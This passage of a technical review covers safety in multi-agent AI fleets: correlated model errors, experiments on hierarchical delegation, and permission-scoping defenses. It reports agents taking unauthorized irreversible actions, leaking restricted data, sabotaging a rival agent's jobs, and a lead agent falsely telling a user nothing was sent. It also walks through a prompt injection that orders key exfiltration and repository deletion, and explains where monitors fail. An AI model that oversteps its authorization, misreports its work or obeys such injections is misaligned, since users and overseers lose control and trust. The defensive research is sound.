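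A fresh context can help even when the model stays the same. In an earlier experiment, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) scored reviews by combining the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. A reviewing subagent normally starts with a fresh context. A change of role may help too, since models that followed attacks in the injection experiments usually recognized those attacks when their only task was to classify the page.

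A reviewer that guards permissions does the most harm when it approves a harmful change. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, fitted a statistical model to 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 language models, letting the correlation between errors differ for good and bad cases. This model predicted the losses of voting committees better than one that assumed independent errors. An operator should therefore test a panel of reviewers on harmful changes separately, because reviewers that make different errors on good changes may still all approve the same harmful one.

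### Arguments for and against mixing models

The case for mixing different models is strongest where agents check or outvote one another. In the prediction markets, different models had a lower correlation (ρ) than copies of one model. In the code study, votes that included several models achieved more of the possible gain.

The choice of models also matters. Tieman and Markou looked for differences between models that predict whether they fail independently. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compressed as one file than separately, after removing the effects of length and character frequency. Texts with similar patterns compress well together, so this indirectly measures whether two models produce their answers in similar ways. Pairs that were less similar by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though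 the relationship was modest. Once this measure was held fixed, differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict fewer shared errors.

Tieman and Markou then used the measure to choose groups of five models. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equal accuracy. Tieman and Markou left tool-using agents for future work.

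Much of the correlation remains when the models come from different companies. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured a correlation (ρ) of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers on a mixed set of questions. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen also tested 67 models on a mathematics benchmark and found that they all failed the same 5.2% of problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. That estimate rests on 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared mistake.

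*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The chance level for this measure is above zero because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three models that answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

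Adding weaker models to a vote can reduce accuracy more than their diversity improves it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4%, but the vote provided no way to identify which one. No combination in the study by Nogueira and colleagues beat its strongest single model either.

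Using different models for the workers, rather than the reviewers, has a further drawback when one failure is enough to cause harm. Suppose each model has a weakness that an attacker finds in 0.1% of runs and that compromises every copy. A fleet of 1,000 copies of one model then has a 0.1% chance of losing every subagent. If the operator splits the fleet between two models with unrelated weaknesses, there is about a 0.2% chance of losing half. With per-agent scoping, the split makes losing every repository at once far less likely. But if every subagent can reach all the repositories, the split doubles the chance of total loss, because half the fleet is enough to ruin them all.

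The added model may also be easier to attack. If agents fail independently, moving half of a 1,000-agent fleet from a model with a 0.1% failure rate to one with a 1% failure rate raises the chance of at least one failure from 63% to 99.6%. A second provider also means another credential to protect and another company that receives the fleet's data.

A second model also doesn't help with weaknesses in the software around it. Ghanem points out that roles with the same tools, prompts and sources can share the same injection flaws. He recommends using different models for building and checking, but prefers conventional tools such as code analyzers wherever they apply, because they don't share a language model's blind spots. These tools can check only some kinds of errors, so an analyzer can find a memory error but can't tell whether the user wanted a branch deleted.

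## Experiments that vary the number and arrangement of agents

Agents can overstep because of how they pass work to one another, even if nobody attacks them. In *MASDRIFT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the same tasks and tools to a single agent, to groups of peers and to trees of supervisors and workers. They planted no injections or malicious agents, so every violation arose while agents were carrying out ordinary requests.

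### Office tasks with reserved actions

The benchmark contains 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and customer support. Each task asks for preparatory work and reserves other actions until the user approves them. In one finance task, the agents have to check the week's vendor payments against purchase orders, flag anomalies and draft a payment batch. They also have tools to issue the payments, email the vendors and post the amounts to the ledger, but the user wants to approve the batch before any of this is done. On average, a task provides about 11 tools and reserves about three actions, nearly all of them irreversible.

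Software compared every tool call with the task's list of reserved actions and counted a match as an unauthorized action if the call took effect. The count therefore doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what an agent intended.

The tasks ran in nine arrangements. One was a single agent, and three were groups of 2, 4 or 8 peers in which any agent could hand the work to any other. Three were trees with one, two or three levels of supervisors. Each supervisor had two agents below it, so the trees had 2, 4 or 8 workers at the bottom and 3, 7 or 15 agents in total. The other two arrangements repeated the four-peer group and the two-level tree with specialized roles, such as analyst or quality checker. Five of the six model configurations used one model throughout, and the sixth mixed a strong model with a weaker one.

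### Wider groups and deeper trees

The table shows results averaged across the five single-model configurations. The last column is the number of reserved actions carried out divided by the total number of tool calls.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Tool calls per task | Unauthorized actions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% | 6 | 0.7 |
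| 2 peers | 87.0% | 0.8% | 10 | 1.2 |
| 4 peers | 86.3% | 0.8% | 10 | 1.3 |
| 8 peers | 85.7% | 0.6% | 10 | 1.2 |
| Tree, 1 level, 2 workers | 93.9% | 2.7% | 15 | 4.9 |
| Tree, 2 levels, 4 workers | 98.1% | 11.7% | 33 | 10.6 |
| Tree, 3 levels, 8 workers | 98.6% | 19.8% | 69 | 11.1 |

Xu and colleagues found that unauthorized actions occurred in at most 0.8% of tasks as the number of peers rose from two to eight. With supervisors, the rate rose from 2.7% at one level to 19.8% at three, even though the deepest tree had the same number of workers as the largest peer group. Adding the third level raised the task completion rate by half a percentage point and the rate of unauthorized actions by eight points. The researchers attribute the added risk to the supervisor layers rather than the number of agents.

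The peer groups are a weaker test of agent numbers than they appear. A peer run had to end after six handoffs, so at most seven of the eight peers could take part, and eight peers made no more tool calls than two. In a tree, every supervisor had to delegate to both agents below it, so all eight workers received work. The result shows that extra peers do little harm when they add no work, but it leaves open whether eight busy peers would be as safe as two.

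The additional tool calls explain part of the increase in unauthorized actions in the trees. If each call carried the same independent risk as in the one-level tree, 69 calls would produce an unauthorized action in about 12% of tasks, compared with the measured 19.8%. The number of unauthorized actions per 1,000 calls doubled from one level to two, which must have a cause other than the number of calls. That rate barely changed from two levels to three, so the additional calls account for nearly all of the increase between those levels.

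The instructions also differed. Workers in a tree were told to complete their part fully and use every relevant tool, while peers were told only to contribute whatever would help. This may have encouraged tree workers both to finish more tasks and to exceed the user's authorization. But supervisors had to state the limits of that authorization under a separate heading in every message to the agents below them, a reminder that peers did not get.

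Models varied widely in how often they took unauthorized actions. In the three-level tree, Qwen3.7 Plus did so in 33.5% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1.0%. Peers were not safer than trees in every respect. When DeepSeek V4 Flash ran the agents, sensitive information reached someone outside its permitted audience in 14.2% of tasks with two peers and 18.0% with eight, compared with 8% to 13% in the trees. A language model judged these disclosures, so these rates are less certain than the counts of reserved actions.

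### Where the restriction gets lost

A user's request contains a goal and a restriction, and a supervisor has to restate both for the next agent. Xu and colleagues argue that the supervisor usually preserves the goal but may lose the restriction. They had a language model read the handoffs and identify the first one that weakened or omitted the restriction. About 88% of the losses it located occurred at the first handoff, and even in the three-level trees, 72% did.

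Unauthorized actions increased with tree depth, although deeper trees did not lose the restriction more often. According to the paper, deeper trees had more agents and tool calls after the point where the restriction was lost, so there were more chances to violate it. This would explain the increase.

Ma and colleagues found a similar loss at the first handoff when they followed a request for a customer discount through a chain of agents with six different roles. A finance manager had expressed tentative personal support, but the responsible committee had not considered the request. Of 146 first summaries, 137 left out how tentative the support was. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email gave the customer a false account of whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. The discount's status became distorted in 96 runs, but later agents caught the error before it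 reached the customer in 60 of them.

For most models in the office tasks, however, lost restrictions cannot explain most of the violations. In three-level trees running on Qwen3.7 Plus, the judging model found a lost restriction in only 1.3% of tasks, but 33.5% had an unauthorized action. Across the five single-model teams, at most about 15% of the violations in three-level trees could have followed a recorded loss. The judging model missed about one loss in six compared with human labels, which is far too few to account for the other violations. Most of the agents that overstepped therefore seem to have received the restriction and acted anyway. The 88% figure also describes mainly one model, since three quarters of the located losses came from teams led by GPT-5.6 Sol.

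### A strong lead with weaker workers

Lost restrictions mattered more in the mixed team, which had GPT-5.6 Sol as its lead and the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano in every other role. Averaged over the four tree arrangements, this team took an unauthorized action in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for the all-Sol team and 9.4% for the all-Nano team.

In the all-Sol trees, the judging model found that Sol dropped the restriction when delegating in about 47% of tasks, but Sol's workers rarely used the reserved tools even without the reminder. Nano dropped the restriction in fewer than 2% of tasks when it led a team, but its workers were more likely to take reserved actions. The mixed team had a Sol lead and Nano workers, so the lead often dropped a restriction that its workers needed. Testing Sol on its own would have given a company little warning of this problem. Xu and colleagues point out that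 companies have a financial reason to choose this arrangement, because cheap workers make large teams affordable.

The results for each depth suggest a further condition:

| Team | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Sol as lead, GPT-5.4 Nano elsewhere | 2.7% | 32.0% | 39.5% |
| All GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0% | 7.7% | 15.3% |

With one level of supervision, the mixed team took unauthorized actions less often than the all-Nano team, even though the restriction got lost in 57% of the mixed team's tasks. In the mixed peer groups, the restriction got lost in 41% to 47% of tasks, but at most 0.3% of tasks had an unauthorized action. A lead that lost the restriction and weaker workers were therefore not enough to cause frequent violations. The rate rose sharply only with a second level of supervision, where Nano also supervised other agents from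 the middle level.

One recorded run shows how a middle supervisor can fail. A user asked a two-level team to prepare a child's immunization record for a nurse to review before anything went to the child's school. The lead passed this restriction on, but one of the two middle supervisors sent its workers empty messages. Both workers could still infer the goal from their assigned part of the task, and both sent the record to the school. In the other branch, where the restriction reached the agents, they stopped at a draft and asked the user. The lead then told the user that nothing had gone to the school, so the user had no reason to look for a problem.

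### From one team to a fleet

Depth, handoffs and tool calls all increased together in the trees, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the results to each arrangement as a whole. A better test would give a shallow tree and a deep one the same number of tool calls, or keep the depth fixed and vary the number of workers under each supervisor.

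That second comparison matters most for a fleet like the one in the repository example, where one orchestrator directly starts a thousand subagents. In the experiment, no supervisor had more than two agents directly below it, and supervisors delegated to them one at a time instead of in parallel. The one-level tree is the closest match because the fleet is also one level deep, but its 2.7% came from a team of three.

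The percentages describe tasks, not subagents. A company that gave 1,000 separate tasks to one-level teams could expect an unauthorized action in about 27 of the tasks, compared with about 198 for three-level teams. The experiment had no attacker, so these figures do not measure how often a fleet would encounter a prompt injection.

The tasks used invented office records and excluded coding and open-web browsing. Each combination of task, team and arrangement ran only once. Judging by the paper's token totals, the all-Sol team appears to have attempted only 200 of the 600 tasks in each arrangement, so its 1.5% in two-level trees would represent three tasks. The counts of lost restrictions are not fully consistent. For Qwen3.7 Plus, the reported rates imply about 55 losses across all team arrangements, but the breakdown by handoff lists 733. The counts of unauthorized actions do not depend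 on these figures, and the difference between peers and trees appeared in all the single-model teams except the all-Sol team, where both rates were very low. Checking each tool call against the user's original request also reduced violations in every configuration.

### What an error amplification of 17.2 means

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) appears to show a far larger effect of arrangement. It reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under central coordination. These figures are not failure rates, so they do not show that a fleet without an orchestrator to check its work is extremely unreliable.

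The study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a benchmark, a model and an arrangement of agents. The six benchmarks include financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in a crafting game. The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents whose outputs are joined, agents under an orchestrator, peers who debate, and a hybrid with both an orchestrator and direct communication between peers. All used the same tools and prompts and roughly the same computing budget. The main analysis covers teams of up to four agents, and a smaller test went up to nine.

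A team of four agents could not fail 17 times as often as a single agent. Even if one member's error is enough to make the whole team fail, the chance of at least one error among N agents, each with error probability p, is at most Np. Four agents can therefore fail at most four times as often as one. The limit is lower here because single agents already failed on about 53% of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would fail less than twice as often.

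The factor of 17.2 is a "trace-level" measure, which the paper defines as the extra computation caused by coordination failures, estimated from the text tokens in the agents' logs. The paper puts the ordinary ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and independent teams on 37.0%, so the teams failed 1.18 times as often. Teams under an orchestrator succeeded on 46.3%, failing 1.01 times as often as single agents. Central coordination therefore worked better than independence, but its factor of 4.4 does not mean that errors were four times as common as with single agents.

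The trace-level factor is hard to interpret even as a measure of work. The independent agents exchanged no messages, and the paper records no coordination failures among them, yet they have the highest factor, 17.2. Their runs used only 58% more tokens than a single agent's, so the factor cannot be a multiple of the total work.

The factor also did not predict performance. In a regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 configurations, error amplification had no significant effect on success by itself (p = 0.66). Its interaction with the success rate of a single agent was significant (p = 0.022), but not after correcting for the number of coefficients they tested. The researchers used one value of the factor for each arrangement across all benchmarks, so the regression has little information to separate error amplification from other features of an arrangement. The number of agents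 was not a significant predictor by itself either (p = 0.49).

The type of task mattered more. An orchestrator raised average success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because several agents could study different sources at once. In the crafting game, where each step depends on the one before, it lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%. Teams generally helped less on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

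The study also shows that team size is a poor measure of activity. A single agent took about 7 turns of reasoning and response per task. Three independent agents took about 11 in total, while three debating agents took about 26. If every turn is a chance to misuse a permission, two teams of the same size can have very different numbers of chances to do so. Similarly, in the office tasks, peer groups of different sizes made the same number of tool calls, while deeper trees made many more.

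Kim and colleagues scored whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they stayed within their authority. Agents can complete more tasks while exceeding their authority more often, as in the office experiment, where the three-level trees completed the most tasks and took the most unauthorized actions. An orchestrator needs to check whether the user allowed the work as well as whether it is finished and correct.

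### Permitted payments that break a shared cap

A team can also break a rule even when each agent stays within its own limit, as in the customer-service simulation by Ma and colleagues. One customer opens five tickets in one quarter, and each goes to a different agent (support, retention, billing, service recovery or escalation). Each agent may pay the customer once, up to $20, without approval. Company policy caps the customer's total at $40 per quarter, but the cap appears only in an employee handbook that the agents have to search for, and no software enforces it.

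The design encourages overspending. A language model plays the customer, asks each agent for compensation and conceals earlier payments. Paying the customer raises the satisfaction score, which is a performance target for some of the agents. Looking up past payments takes six simulated minutes, while the target for resolving a ticket is six to ten minutes. The researchers ran each of ten models three times under mild performance pressure and three times under strong pressure, which included warnings from a manager.

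The agents' payments, each permitted on its own, together exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs (78.3%). The rate rose from 70.0% under mild pressure to 86.7% under strong pressure, and the average amount a customer received rose from about $63 to about $72. Each of the ten models exceeded the cap in at least two of its six runs, and five exceeded it in all six.

Missing information about the other agents' payments was only part of the problem. In 69% of the runs that exceeded the cap, the agent whose payment crossed it could already see how much the customer had received. Only one of these 48 runs contained an explicit acknowledgment of the cap. One of the 48 did not meet the researchers' definition of a joint violation through permitted payments. In one run, the first three payments added up to exactly $40. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10, and the service-recovery agent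 then read the new total of $50 and paid $15. A shared record would not have prevented this, because the agents also needed to know the rule and apply it to the total. After the researchers repaired the workflow, the customer's total stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs, which used a single model.

This failure requires several agents, because two payments of $20 reach the cap and only a third exceeds it. But the experiment always used five paying agents, so it does not show how the violation rate changes with team size. The rates also depend on a customer who exploits the gap. A fleet might break a shared limit less often if each subagent spent money only when its task required it.

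### Access obtained through another agent

Agents can also combine their permissions when one asks another for help. In a second experiment by Ma and colleagues, an employee's assistant could search only a public directory, while specialist agents in human resources, finance and security could read full records. The employee asked an ordinary planning question, which the assistant passed to a specialist. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs (77.8%). The specialists disclosed it in 73 runs, and the assistant passed it on in all but three.

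Each specialist could ask who had made the request and what that person was allowed to see, but none did in any of the 90 runs. The researchers deliberately chose a weak setup, in which the employee's identity did not accompany the request and the specialists' instructions favored complete answers. The result therefore shows what can happen without controls, but does not estimate how often companies leak data this way.

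It does reveal a gap in per-agent scoping. The assistant's own permissions were narrow, but it could obtain almost anything a specialist would return. In the repository example, a subagent with a token for one repository could have the same problem if it can ask the orchestrator to change another. The subagent can then do whatever other agents will do for it, so those agents have to check the permissions of whoever made the original request.

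## Experiments on narrowing each agent's permissions

An operator has to apply per-agent scoping in several places, because a limit in one place can leave a gap in another.

### How scoping works

Each subagent's credential needs its own limits, because a subagent with a restricted tool list may still hold a credential that covers every repository. A short lifetime also makes a stolen or forgotten credential less useful. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a short-lived credential each time it approves a request to use a tool. In the paper's banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer.

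An orchestrator also needs a way to pass on only part of its permissions. A macaroon, a type of token introduced in 2014, does this with a chain of signatures. The issuing service signs the token with a secret key. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction, such as "only repository 417", and compute a new signature from the restriction and the old signature. The holder then passes on the restricted token with only the new signature. The recipient can't remove the restriction because that would require the old signature, which nobody can feasibly compute from the new one. The service can confirm that no restriction is missing by recomputing the signatures from its secret key.

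*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to agents, but keeps the permissions in a table outside the language model. A subagent's grant may include only purposes, types of data, operations and destinations that its parent's grant includes, and it must allow fewer further handoffs than the parent's. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that if every handoff only narrows permissions, no subagent can reach anything its parent could not, however long the chain of handoffs.

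This guarantee applies to each subagent separately. Suresh and Gao's rule, for example, compares a subagent's allowance of calls with its parent's. Under that rule alone, 1,000 subagents could each receive the parent's full allowance, so the fleet still needs a shared limit.

Finally, a component outside the model has to check each call when the agent makes it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends checking whether the current step needs the tool, what the call's arguments are and how much data comes back. Suresh and Gao's system also traces where sensitive arguments came from. If the recipient of a payment appears only in an untrusted document, it refuses the payment even though the agent has permission to send money.

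### One subagent from start to revocation

In the repository example, a user asks for updates to 1,000 repositories. A trusted program turns the request into a first grant, which lets the orchestrator change those repositories, read public web pages, report to the user and hand work on once. The orchestrator then requests a narrower grant for one subagent, which covers only repository 417 and public web pages and doesn't let the subagent hand work on. The monitor compares the two grants, approves the narrower one and records the first as its parent. It would have refused a request for access to the payroll database, because the orchestrator doesn't have that access.

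The subagent reads a library's release notes, which contain a prompt injection with instructions to send the project's secret keys to an outside address and delete repository 12. The subagent tries to do both, but the monitor blocks it because neither the address nor repository 12 is in the grant. If the instructions had been to add a hidden flaw to repository 417, the monitor would have allowed the change.

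In Suresh and Gao's system, refusals also lower an agent's trust score. The score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% with each refusal, so by default an agent loses permission to change anything after the second refusal and all its permissions after the third. Because each agent has its own score, a page that misled each of 1,000 subagents once would not shut any of them down. An operator would also need to count refusals across the fleet.

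When the job ends or the user cancels it, the operator revokes the grant. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' system, this also revokes every grant derived from it. Otherwise, a subagent waiting in a queue could start work after the user had canceled the job. In five tests of this situation, the system refused all five late actions, while a fixed list of permitted destinations allowed them all.

Revoking permissions can't undo what other agents have already read. *Airlock* (2026) tested a home assistant that read a shared schedule containing a corrupted entry. It reports that blocking the schedule's source after the assistant had read the schedule still allowed 13 faulty lamp commands per run, the same number as taking no action.

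### What scoping leaves unchanged

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measures how often a model follows an injection separately from how often damage results. Five small models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. Each time a model chose an action after reading an injection, the test software submitted the same request under a broad credential and three credentials limited to the task, resetting the environment in between.

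The models chose 2,054 actions outside the user's task. With the broad credential, 1,649 of them took effect, or 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions depending on the model, and with the limited credentials none did. Hagverdiyev notes that a correctly enforced limit should produce zero, and the researcher had specified the right permissions for every task. But the models' decisions were the same with both kinds of credential. In the repository example, limiting each subagent's permissions would likewise leave the chance of at least one compromised subagent at 63%, while cutting the expected loss from 632 repositories to 1.

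Refusing an action doesn't necessarily disrupt the rest of the job. After a refusal, the models chose a safe next step in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the credential, and took no harmful action. The test did not measure whether they finished the user's task correctly.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested attacks on whole workflows run by Qwen2.5-7B, another small model. Private data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without their monitor and in 9 with it. All 45 runs without an attack finished their tasks. The nine leaks occurred in code reviews, where the agent had permission to post a comment that outsiders could read. The researchers prove that a monitor that ignores message content cannot stop an agent from sending a secret to a permitted public destination. A subagent in the repository example could leak a secret key the same way, by saving it in a public repository.

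In a related test with scripted agents, a filter that blocked any message containing the protected data stopped every leak, but only 20% of ordinary tasks finished.

The protection also depends on the permissions granted at the start. When the researchers added one outside address to the permitted destinations for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor worked as designed.

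### Two ways to preserve a user's restriction

In the office tasks described earlier, agents often carried out actions that the user had reserved for later approval. Xu and colleagues tested two defenses against this. In both, a separate language model first reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes one rule per tool. Each rule specifies what the tool may act on and whether the user has authorized its use now, reserved it for later or forbidden it.

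In the first defense, these original rules stay outside the team of agents. Software checks every tool call against them and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. In the second, each handoff between agents includes the rules. A language model that doesn't see the user's original request narrows them to fit the next agent's subtask, and ordinary code discards any change that would widen them.

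The table shows averages over the eight arrangements with more than one agent. The first three columns of figures show the share of tasks with an unauthorized action, and the last two show the change in completed tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | No defense | Checked against the request | Narrowed at each handoff | Completion change, checked | Completion change, narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
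| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% | +0.7 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | −1.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | +1.1 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
| Sol as lead, Nano elsewhere | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | −4.5 | −36.3 |

Checking against the original request reduced unauthorized actions in every configuration and lowered task completion by 1.6 points overall. Narrowing permissions at each handoff nearly eliminated unauthorized actions, but it lowered completion by up to 36.3 points because it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required. Xu and colleagues explain that delegating agents narrowed the rules too far because they couldn't foresee what later agents would need. Checking against the original request used 7% to 19% more tokens, and narrowing at each handoff used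 16% to 42% more.

The first defense would have looked stronger with an attentive user. The experiment had no live user, so software approved every request for confirmation, and most of the remaining unauthorized actions followed these approvals. When the researchers recalculated the results with every confirmation refused, unauthorized actions fell to at most 0.1% of tasks. Task completion fell by a further 1.1 percentage points or less in five configurations and by 5.8 points for Sol.

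A large fleet could generate more confirmation requests than a person can consider carefully. The defense triggered these requests on about 1.1% to 2.7% of tool calls. At 15 calls per task, the average for one-level trees, 1,000 tasks would produce roughly 170 to 400 requests. A user who approved them all without reading them would get the weaker protection shown in the table.

The losses in the second defense probably came from letting language models choose the limits, rather than from the rule against widening them. The monitor by Tran-Truong and colleagues follows the same rule, yet it finished every ordinary task, because people had written templates for the grants. The repository example also needs little judgment, because a script can give each subagent a token for the repository on its line of the list. It also has only one handoff, so there is only one point where permissions could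 be narrowed too far.

### Attack rates, completed work and overhead

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead use mandatory access control, in which fixed rules apply whatever the agents decide. Their system, SEAgent, labels each tool by what it does, how sensitive it is and whether its output is trustworthy. It also records how information moves between tools and agents. One rule blocks a sensitive change if unverified outside content came earlier on the same information path, even if another agent read that content.

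On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On one of the separate benchmarks used to measure ordinary work, SEAgent changed the share of correct tool calls from 70% to 75% on one-tool tasks, from 79% to 71% on two-tool tasks, and from 63% to 68% on longer tasks. Its average running times stayed within about three seconds of the unprotected agent's. In another version of this test, which used SEAgent's memory component, accuracy fell from 73% to 68%, and one-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8.

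There is less evidence on teams of agents. In two multi-agent scenarios, SEAgent completed slightly to moderately more tasks than an unprotected team and used 32% to 39% fewer tokens. But in both scenarios a language model simulated the tools, so the researchers did not enforce the access rules. They demonstrated the protection against one agent misusing another in a case study with a smart lock.

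SEAgent wrongly blocked two ordinary tasks, both after the agent consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, although anyone can edit it. In the repository example, every subagent reads outside release notes and then changes code, so the same rule would stop the whole fleet if the operator labeled code changes as sensitive. Labeling the release notes as trusted would let the work continue but remove the protection against injections in them.

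Suresh and Gao's system allows more such work because it checks the particular action and its arguments. They tested it on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from another benchmark, InjecAgent. None succeeded with GPT-5.4. Across the models and benchmarks, the share of user tasks completed under attack stayed within 4.2 percentage points of the share completed by unprotected agents. They ran each condition only once. They also wrote the policies for these benchmarks themselves, so the results show how well the system enforces good policies but not how easily a company could write them.

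These systems should resist rewording better than a detector does, because rewording an injection doesn't change what the rules permit. An attacker can still look for a harmful action within the rules. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried 26 attacks, most of which deliberately stayed within an agent's permissions. Three of the attacks leaked data, all through the public code-review comment.

### The objection that assignments change too quickly

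Kanchi (2026) argues in *Permitted but Unauthorized* that real systems can't scope permissions to individual tasks. Organizations assign permissions by role, and they don't rewrite their access rules for each support ticket. Roles change slowly, while assignments can change every hour. Kanchi concludes that agents will hold more permissions than their assignments need, and that they should stay within those assignments themselves, as employees do.

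Kanchi tested whether they do so. Two agents running the same model each had to prepare one software release on a shared build system. Each could technically cancel the other's jobs, although its written assignment covered only its own release. The experiment varied whether an agent's reward depended on beating the other, whether its list of suggested actions included interfering with the other release, and whether that list described the effect. The tools for interfering were available throughout. Each model had 52 runs per condition:

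| Reward depends on | Interference listed | Effect described | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the other | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The figures are the numbers of runs in which an agent interfered. Sonnet 4.5 interfered in between none and all of its runs, depending on the condition, even though the agents' permissions were the same throughout. Changing only how a tool menu presents its options could therefore change how often agents overstep.

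Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 runs across this setting and a second one. Each condition had only 10 or 20 runs per model, and no interference in 10 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The models' explanations usually mentioned harm or fairness, and only about 28% mentioned whose job it was. A model that reasons this way might still overstep when the action looks harmless.

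In the second setting, two agents handled security incidents with deadlines. Kanchi added a monitor that refused any action on an incident assigned to the other agent. In 40 runs without it, Sonnet 4.5 interfered 27 times and DeepSeek 24 times, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15 and 14 runs, respectively. The monitor reduced both kinds of failure to zero and made no additional model calls. A second language model that reviewed each action worked nearly as well, with one missed deadline, but added 10 to 30 calls per run.

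An agent could still harm others by exaggerating the severity of its own incident to take a shared slot. Neither safeguard stopped this because the action was within the agent's assignment.

This experiment weakens the objection because the monitor enforced hourly assignments without changing anyone's role. It compared each call with a record of who was responsible for what, which in practice scoped access to the task even though the underlying permissions stayed broad. Kanchi also concludes that enforcement must sit below the model until models reliably respect their assignments.

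### Choosing the right scope

The objection is more persuasive when nobody has a clear record of what each agent needs. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) tested models that had to choose the tools and files for each subagent. The orchestrator Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a file-permission precision (the share of granted access that was appropriate) of only 35.4%. Training on examples based on written procedures raised precision to 59.5% and task completion from 45.0% to 56.6%, but much of the access the model granted was still unnecessary.

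Tight limits cause the opposite problem by blocking tools that ordinary tasks need. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) derived the permitted tools from a task's stated objective before the agent started. This cut successful attacks by about 93%, but at least 15% of ordinary tasks needed a tool outside the limits. The attack records came from an older agent. In a small trial, a newer agent followed none of 20 injections even without the defense.

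There may also be no single correct set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that a task can have several different sets that are each sufficient and cannot be reduced further. Ranking these sets by a vendor's risk levels may not help. For example, one Microsoft scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 service addresses and one that reaches 355.

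Companies often leave permissions broad, as Kanchi's argument would predict. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. But permissions are relatively easy to narrow when each subagent in a fleet handles one named repository, because the orchestrator's list already determines the scope. Narrowing them is harder in an investigation where the next step depends on the last finding, and the agents may need to request more access as they go.

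Training models to stay within their limits can help in such cases. Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and reduced its use of excess authority from 4.56% to 0.79%, as reported in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*. If that lower rate applied to each job, 1,000 agents would still exceed their authority about eight times per run. Tu and Tu present the training as a supplement to permission checks.

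### Standards for agent identity and delegation

Existing standards cover parts of this design. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one program use another service on someone's behalf. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, uses OAuth-style authorization for web connections. Under MCP, a service should accept only tokens meant for it.

DPoP, an extension to OAuth, ties a token to a private key. Each request must carry a fresh proof made with that key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The proof covers the request's method and address but not its contents. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, adding DPoP to scoping prevented no additional harmful actions, because a compromised agent still has its own key and can use it to sign harmful requests.

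Guidance on identity is less settled. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites industry advice to give each agent its own identity and specific permissions, but a similar proposal from the US standards agency is still a concept paper. Researchers also lack agreed criteria for comparing permission systems, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

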